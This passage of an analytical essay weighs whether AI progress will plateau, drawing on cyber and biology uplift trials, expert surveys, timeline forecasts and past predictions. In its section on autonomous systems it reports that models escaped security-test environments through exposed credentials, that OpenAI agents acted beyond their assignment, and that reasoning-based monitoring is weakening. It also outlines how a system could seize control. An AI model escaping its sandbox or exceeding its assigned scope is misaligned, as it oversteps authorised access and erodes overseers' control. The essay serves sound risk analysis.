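Outsiders also cannot judge how much insight the discoveries took, because the companies have not named the affected algorithms, disclosed their methods, or explained how the researchers and the models divided the work. But even if this danger did require insight, the case undermines the plateau argument, because the insight came from work with models built by current methods. The insight is also needed only once, since anyone who learned how to exploit such a weakness could do so without another original idea.

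### Trials in biology

The main worry about misuse in biology is that AI might help untrained people make a known biological weapon. Researchers have studied this by randomly assigning people to work with or without a language model.

In a trial of Claude Opus 4 that Anthropic published in May 2025, small groups wrote plans for acquiring a biological weapon. The group with only the internet scored an average of 25%, and the group that also had Opus 4 without its safeguards scored an average of 63%. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) compared novices on eight sets of computer-based problems relevant to biosecurity. Novices with language models were about four times as accurate as those with only the internet. On three of the four sets that had expert scores, the novices with language models also beat the experts, who had worked without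 AI.

Results in a real laboratory were much weaker. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) gave 153 novices eight weeks to attempt five tasks that together represent skills used in virology (*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*). Four of the 77 people with language models completed the main sequence of tasks, compared with five of the 76 who had only the internet. The group with language models did better on four of the five individual tasks, but chance could explain each difference. The researchers estimated from the pooled tasks that language models made success 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.6.

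The trial could easily have missed a doubling of the completion rate, because so few people in either group finished. Still, the contrast with the written tests suggests that a lack of hands-on skill was a large obstacle, and that participants did not quickly gain that skill from a model's text. This obstacle gives some protection, but overcoming it doesn't require fundamental insight, since trained biologists already have the skill.

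The models in these trials date from 2025 and are much weaker than today's best. The trials also did not test whether AI can invent a biological threat unlike any known one, which Pachocki lists among the dangers of technologies that AI might enable. GPT-6's protein designs show that a general-purpose model can produce some new biological designs, but making a protein stick to a chosen target is far simpler than designing an organism.

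### Systems acting on their own

During security evaluations in the summer of 2026, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real systems outside the tests. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that most got in by basic means, such as exposed login details. Leaving a test environment therefore took no more insight than the ordinary attacks did.

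Human control is the larger obstacle to this kind of harm, and Pachocki thinks it is getting harder to maintain. OpenAI monitors its models mainly by reading the reasoning they write before they act. This is becoming less reliable, partly because models can now do more without writing their reasoning down. In one incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, OpenAI's agents followed a rule against manipulating people but took other actions outside their assignment. Pachocki also expects the line between misuse and autonomous harm to blur, since an agent trained to do damage may go further than its operator intended.

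The gravest scenarios, in which a system takes lasting control away from people, require much more than breaking into computers. The system would probably have to pursue a plan for months, recover from setbacks and outwit opponents who had noticed it. No system has shown that it can do this. Breaking into a computer also suits reinforcement learning unusually well, because an attempt either gains access or doesn't. The theory of verifiable tasks would therefore predict success at it, and that success is weak evidence about political strategy, where nobody can practise thousands of times against a reliable scoring rule.

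This is a good reason to doubt that today's systems could seize control, but it doesn't establish that a system would need fundamental insight to do so. People have seized power many times without discovering anything. Today's systems may lack skill at long and contested projects, and that skill could improve through many small steps.

### If progress stopped now

A plateau at today's level would remove the dangers that depend on abilities no current system has shown. These abilities include carrying out long-term strategy against determined opponents and developing weapons that need new science in fields where testing an idea is slow or expensive. These dangers are among the worst possible outcomes, so a plateau would still be very valuable.

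AI-assisted cyberattacks would continue after a plateau, and would probably get worse at first. KBY Technologies reports that open models trail the best ones by four to six months, and that the NCSC expects abilities like those in AISI's test to reach open models during 2027. Attackers could then use those abilities without any company's safeguards. Over time, a plateau would help defenders, because they could replace old systems and adopt new cryptography while the attackers' tools stayed the same.

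A plateau would not stop discoveries either. A model that can help find a weakness in one cryptographic system can examine others, even if it never improves. AI would also still help with biology, though the 2025 trials can't show how much today's models help. Models would still sometimes exceed their instructions, and the number of incidents could grow as companies ran more models.

How much a plateau protects people depends on when it comes. If progress had stopped in March 2026, no publicly released model would have completed even AISI's earlier, weakly defended network. Since then, two models have broken into AISI's harder network in every run they completed.

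## Surveys, forecasts and the record of past predictions

People often ask experts whether and when AI progress will stall. The experts disagree widely, and in the past they have often predicted too much progress or too little.

### The AAAI survey

Sceptics often cite a survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a professional society. AAAI (2025) published the results in March 2025 in a report on the future of AI research. 76% of respondents thought "scaling up current AI approaches" was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to produce artificial general intelligence (AGI).

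The survey had 475 respondents. About 67% worked mainly in academia and 19% in corporate research, and about a fifth were students. AAAI aimed the survey at its whole community, but its description of the sample omits the number of people invited, so readers can't calculate a response rate. Respondents chose which topics to answer questions about. Slightly over 55% answered questions on reasoning, 31% on robots and other embodied AI, and 36% on the chapter *AI Perception vs. Reality*. If the AGI questions drew a similar share, the 76% is a share of between 150 and 260 people, who may have had stronger opinions than the other respondents.

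The phrase "current AI approaches" was also ambiguous. TechSpot reported the question as being about adding computing power and data to current models, but the phrase could also cover reinforcement learning and longer reasoning. OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, while AAAI was preparing the study.

However respondents understood it, "scaling alone won't produce AGI" is a much weaker claim than "progress will plateau". Someone could answer "very unlikely" while expecting researchers to find the missing ingredient next year, or while expecting scaling to bring large gains for another decade and then stop just short of AGI. Similarly, an engineer in 1935 could have said, correctly, that better propellers would never take an aircraft past the speed of sound, yet propeller aircraft kept getting faster for another ten years, and by then there were jets. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief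 AI scientist, said in February 2025 that nobody would reach human-level AI "by just scaling up LLMs" (large language models), as Fortune (2025) reported, but he was working on a different approach and did not expect the field to stall.

Of the respondents who answered the survey's questions on reasoning, 61.8% thought that at least half of the techniques needed for human-level reasoning would have to be symbolic, meaning based on explicit rules and logic. Four months after AAAI published the survey, language models reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by reasoning in ordinary language. A prediction about the percentage of techniques is too vague to score exactly, but most respondents seem to have underestimated what neural networks could do without symbolic methods.

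### The Stanford AI100 report

Stanford's One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100) asks a panel of experts to assess the field every five years. Its third report came out on November 10, 2026. *AI100 longitudinal study examines how AI has entered the mainstream* (Smith, 2026) reproduces the report's twelve main findings. According to the first, scaling produced the main advances of the past five years but "is running into data and compute constraints", which is shifting the frontier towards reasoning and using more compute when a model is run.

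Despite its headline, *Stanford's 100-year AI study says scaling is running out of road* (Constantin, 2026) describes a forecast of a change in method, not of a plateau. According to Constantin, the study's panel thinks new high-quality data is running short and compute for the leading models costs too much, and it expects the next phase to depend on smarter algorithms, smaller models and more time to reason. Its last finding is that if the current pace continues, "we should expect the next five years to surprise us just as much". The panel also warns that its report "will be out of date by the time you read it". That may already be true of its account of scaling, which describes 2023 to 2025 better than 2026, when the loss of OpenAI's base models began to fall much faster.

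Stanford HAI, the institute that runs AI100, also publishes an annual collection of statistics, the AI Index. The first takeaway of its *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), which Wladawsky-Berger (2026) quotes, is that capability is "accelerating — not plateauing". This is compatible with AI100's report, which describes the limits of scaling as a method, because the Index describes results. AAAI and AI100 are not entirely independent sources on those limits. Michael Wooldridge, who chaired the AI100 panel, also sat on AAAI's, and Peter Norvig, another AI100 panellist, contributed to AAAI's chapter on AGI.

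### How far to trust the answers

Early surveys mostly polled conference attendees. *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2025), a paper by Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom that first appeared in 2016, lists several. One had 21 respondents, all at a 2009 conference on AGI. Another had 35 respondents at a 2011 conference, whose expectations were more cautious.

Later surveys covered researchers who had published at the main machine-learning conferences. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports one from late 2019, in which the combined forecast gave a 50% chance of human-level machine intelligence by 2060. The same team also went back to people who had answered an earlier survey. That group's date had moved from 2062 to 2076, but the group was so small that the change could be due to chance. A 2022 survey again gave 2060. In 2023, the date moved to 2047, according to *Artificial General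 Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field. ChatGPT and GPT-4 had come out in between, and the researchers were apparently reacting to progress more than anticipating it.

Their answers also depend on the wording. The 2023 survey asked some researchers when machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people, and the combined answer was 2047. It asked others when machines could fully automate every occupation, and the combined answer was 2116. An occupation is made up of tasks, so the second date should not be much later than the first, but it was 69 years later. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel"* (2025) describes an even larger gap in a survey about human extinction by 2100. The median answer was 5% when people gave a percentage, but 750,000 times lower when they gave odds of one in some number,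 with examples such as the risk of a lightning strike.

The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the extinction survey, also runs a regular panel of AI experts. In 2025 it described three scenarios for 2030, with slow, moderate or rapid progress, and asked the experts what share of the panel would later choose each one as the best match. The institute reported the 28% answer for the slow scenario as the chance experts gave it of happening. *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, by titotal, pointed out the mistake. Someone who is sure that 28% of the panel will choose the slow scenario thinks there is almost no chance that most of the panel will, so the predicted share can't be read as the scenario's probability. The institute corrected its report.

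Events have already settled one of the panel's 2025 questions, whether AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. These are seven famous questions in mathematics, each with a million-dollar prize. A quarter of the experts gave AI an 81% chance, while another quarter gave only 30%. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (Gusev and Bernal Neira, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the institute that awards the prizes said that one of the seven, the Navier–Stokes problem, "has apparently been settled". In November, Alpöge and Claude proved another, the Riemann hypothesis. If the chance were the same every year, 81% by 2040 would mean about 10% in any one year, and 30% would mean about 2%, so even the optimistic quarter would have been surprised to see a solution so soon.

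A single surprise is a reason not to treat experts' doubts about AI as strong evidence that progress will stall, especially in fields where computers can check the answers, though it doesn't show that experts are always too cautious.

### 2027 or 2050

Two forecasts from 2026 seem far apart. For *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), the Forecasting Research Institute asked when AI would outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming this happens this century, the median date was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters, people with strong records in forecasting tournaments. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026) comes from the AI Futures Project, the group that wrote the scenario *AI 2027*. All its authors think that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027 unless there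 is a substantial deliberate slowdown.

Part of the gap comes from the difference in milestones. The AI Futures Project's date is for one occupation, the one that AI companies have most reason to automate. The institute's date is for the last occupation to be automated, so a single one that is hard to automate, such as psychotherapy or diplomacy, could delay it by decades. Respondents may also give later dates when asked about occupations than when asked about tasks, as they did in 2023.

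But the AI Futures Project also gives a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. That milestone is about as demanding as the institute's, so most of the disagreement remains.

Timing accounts for a few more years of the gap. The institute polled its panel in April and May, before most of the year's mathematical results and before METR estimated that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed. Forecasters who updated in November changed their forecasts substantially. Before then, even the most bullish author at the AI Futures Project had given even odds of automated AI researchers before 2029. Sentinel, another forecasting group, brought its date for superhuman AI forward from 2031 to about 2028. If the institute's panel also brought its dates forward by three years, its medians would be 2047 and 2044, still far later than 2028.

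The remaining disagreement is about how progress works. The AI Futures Project's main evidence is an estimate that AI is already speeding up one company's research. If that effect grows, automating AI research will soon lead to automating almost everything else. If AI instead has to master each occupation separately, using data and measures of success specific to it, the second milestone could come decades after the first. Cotra and Naam have the same dispute over whether AI's contribution to its own improvement will keep growing.

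The median of a large panel's forecasts can hide wide disagreement, while a few people who work together tend to share assumptions. Naam found that the original *AI 2027* scenario implied AI could handle tasks 111 times as long as those it completes 80% of the time inside OpenAI, and 114 times as long as those at Google. The 80% threshold exaggerates this shortfall too, but a hundredfold gap is too large to dismiss for that reason.

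Neither group forecasts a plateau. A median date of 2050 is consistent with either steady progress towards a very demanding milestone or a long stall followed by a new method.

### Fast capabilities and slow effects

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan take a position between expecting superintelligence to remake society and defending the status quo. They call AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly, but they think the speed of its effects will depend more on human and organisational change than on capability. A hospital with a better diagnostic model, for instance, still has to test it, retrain its staff and settle who is responsible for mistakes. They take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research, but don't assume that this would lead to superintelligence.

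If they are right, economic statistics are a poor guide to whether AI has plateaued. The AI100 panel found that AI's impact does not yet show up in macroeconomic data, and concluded that AI "is not yet paying its way". That could be true even if models were improving rapidly.

They also see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. This claim is closer to the plateau argument, since progress on open-ended work could stall while scores in mathematics and programming kept rising, but it supports a prediction of uneven progress more than one of a stall. The gap can grow while performance on both kinds of task improves, and AI's performance on METR's small sample of tasks that need human judgment improved over the past year.

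Slow adoption of AI protects less against misuse than against workplace upheaval. A company may take years to reorganise around AI, but attackers can use it against victims who haven't adopted it. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan call society's resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks, and the rise in AI-assisted cyberattacks during the autumn supports their view.

### Predictions of a wall

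Predictions that AI would stall often combine a specific claim about a method with a broader conclusion about the field, and one can be right when the other is wrong. In 1969, Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert proved that the simplest neural networks, with one layer of adjustable weights, cannot compute certain basic functions, such as whether exactly one of two inputs is switched on. Their proof still holds, but they also guessed that networks with more layers would be a dead end. All the systems described here are based on networks with more layers.

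Some predictions of a stall came true. At AAAI's 1984 conference, Minsky and Roger Schank warned that enthusiasm for AI had become excessive and would end in disappointment. Three years later, the market for specialised AI computers collapsed. AAAI's report describes several such "winters" and attributes them to over-promising.

The best-known recent prediction is Gary Marcus's March 2022 article "Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall". *The most underreported and important story in AI right now* (Marcus, 2025) reprints its two central paragraphs. In the first, Marcus argued that predicting words is not the same as genuine comprehension. In the second, he argued that scaling laws are "mere observations that might not hold forever". Neither claim has been refuted, though the second would be hard to refute because it is only that something might happen. GPT-4 came out a year later and was much more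 capable than its predecessors, which counts against the title's claim that deep learning was hitting a wall.

LeCun and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had both publicly mocked the article. By 2025 LeCun had doubts about scaling language models, and pretraining at OpenAI had stalled for a time, so Marcus deserves more credit for his warning than he got in 2022. But he later predicted that letting models reason for longer would probably not be enough to rescue generative AI. He noted that companies were demonstrating the method mainly on mathematics and programming, where they could generate large amounts of checked data, and doubted that it would work as well on open-ended problems. He was right that it would work best in those two fields, but he greatly underestimated how much it would improve models' performance there. He also expected a major market correction, "possibly soon",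 but AI shares didn't fall sharply until about twenty months later.

The claims of late 2024 also need to be judged separately. Sutskever said that the gains from scaling up pretraining, which is one stage of training, had plateaued. He was right at the time, at least about OpenAI. The investor Marc Andreessen said more broadly that models were "sort of hitting the same ceiling on capabilities", but OpenAI contradicted this within weeks when it announced o3's results on the ARC-AGI-1 puzzles. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said only that scaling laws were not physical laws and that some scepticism was healthy, which would be true whether or not progress slowed.

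Epoch AI's index of capabilities was already rising faster than before when Brookings published *Are AI existential risks real and what should we do about them* in 2025. The paper repeated the earlier mistake by describing language models as showing "no signs of the exponential improvements" of 2022 and 2023. It supported this claim with two reasonable observations, that GPT-4.5 was only modestly better than earlier models and that reasoning models made up answers more often than their predecessors.

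In each of these cases since 2022, someone noticed a real limit in one method but underestimated how soon developers would find a way around it.

### Predictions of rapid success

The optimists' record is no better:

| Made in | Prediction | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 1958 | Herbert Simon and Allen Newell: a computer will be world chess champion within ten years | Deep Blue beat the champion in 1997 |
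| 1958 | Simon and Newell: a computer will discover and prove an important new theorem within ten years | Arguably 2026 |
| 1965 | Simon: machines will be able to do "any work a man can do" within twenty years | Still not true |
| 2016 | Geoffrey Hinton: deep learning will outperform radiologists within five years, or perhaps ten | Hospitals still employ radiologists to read scans |
| 2019 | Elon Musk: more than a million Tesla robotaxis on the road in 2020 | Tesla had none in 2020 |
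| 2024 | Musk: AI smarter than any one human by around the end of 2025 | It did not happen by then |

When a computer first proved an important new theorem depends on what counts as important, because earlier programs had proved some new results. If *Quanta Magazine* is right that an AI model first produced a historically significant proof in May 2026, Simon and Newell's prediction was nearly sixty years too early.

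Enthusiasts for scale have also made mistakes, by overlooking what else progress would require. In May 2022, Nando de Freitas, then at DeepMind, declared, "It's all about scale now! The Game is Over!" Scale remained essential, but the large gains of 2024 and 2025 also required reinforcement learning on verifiable tasks.

Self-driving cars show why such forecasts are too optimistic about dates. A car that handles 99% of situations correctly still needs a driver, because the other 1% includes situations that can cause accidents, and the rarest situations take the longest to learn. Waymo now carries passengers without a driver in several American cities, so the forecasters were right that driverless cars were possible but wrong about the date and how easy the last step would be. Other jobs where one error can be disastrous may also take longer to automate than forecast. Mathematics is different,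 because a thousand failed proofs do no harm if only the one that a checker accepts is published.

Forecasters have also underestimated the speed of AI progress. In 2021, Jacob Steinhardt of the University of California, Berkeley, paid professional forecasters to predict the best score on MATH, a set of competition math problems. They expected about 13% by June 2022. The actual score was 50%, close to what they had expected for 2025.

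### Do failed predictions make the next one less likely?

The record since 2022 might suggest that the next person to predict a plateau will be wrong too, and Gusev and Bernal Neira give that inference some support. They argue that a measured limitation is evidence only about one model on one date, so it expires in a way that a measured capability does not, and that since 2019 newer models have overcome such limitations within months. But they also accept that the trend could stop.

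Counting failed predictions exaggerates the evidence. If twenty people announced a plateau in November 2024 and all were wrong, AI progressed through one period, not twenty. It is better to count years. Suppose that every year has the same unknown chance of bringing a plateau, and that all values of this chance seem equally likely at the start. After *n* years without a plateau, the chance of one in the next *k* years is

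*k* / (*n* + *k* + 1).

Deep learning took off in 2012. When Marcus wrote his article ten years later, the formula gave a 5/16, or 31%, chance of a plateau within five years. In 2026, after fourteen years, it gives 5/20, or 25%. By this formula, four years of failed predictions have made a plateau in the next five years only slightly less likely.

Starting the count in 1956, when AI research began as a field, makes little difference. If the AI winters of the 1970s and 1980s count as two plateaus in seventy years, the same method gives about a 19% chance of a plateau in the next five years. These figures are too crude to use as forecasts, but they show that the record is consistent with a substantial chance of a plateau.

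The reason behind a prediction matters more than how many earlier predictions failed. The claim that language models cannot reason well enough to solve new problems has already failed, so anyone repeating it today should need much better evidence than before. A different argument is that progress will slow around 2030 because companies can no longer multiply their spending on chips. The growth in compute has not yet reached that limit, so the failed predictions of 2022 and 2024 are hardly evidence against this argument.
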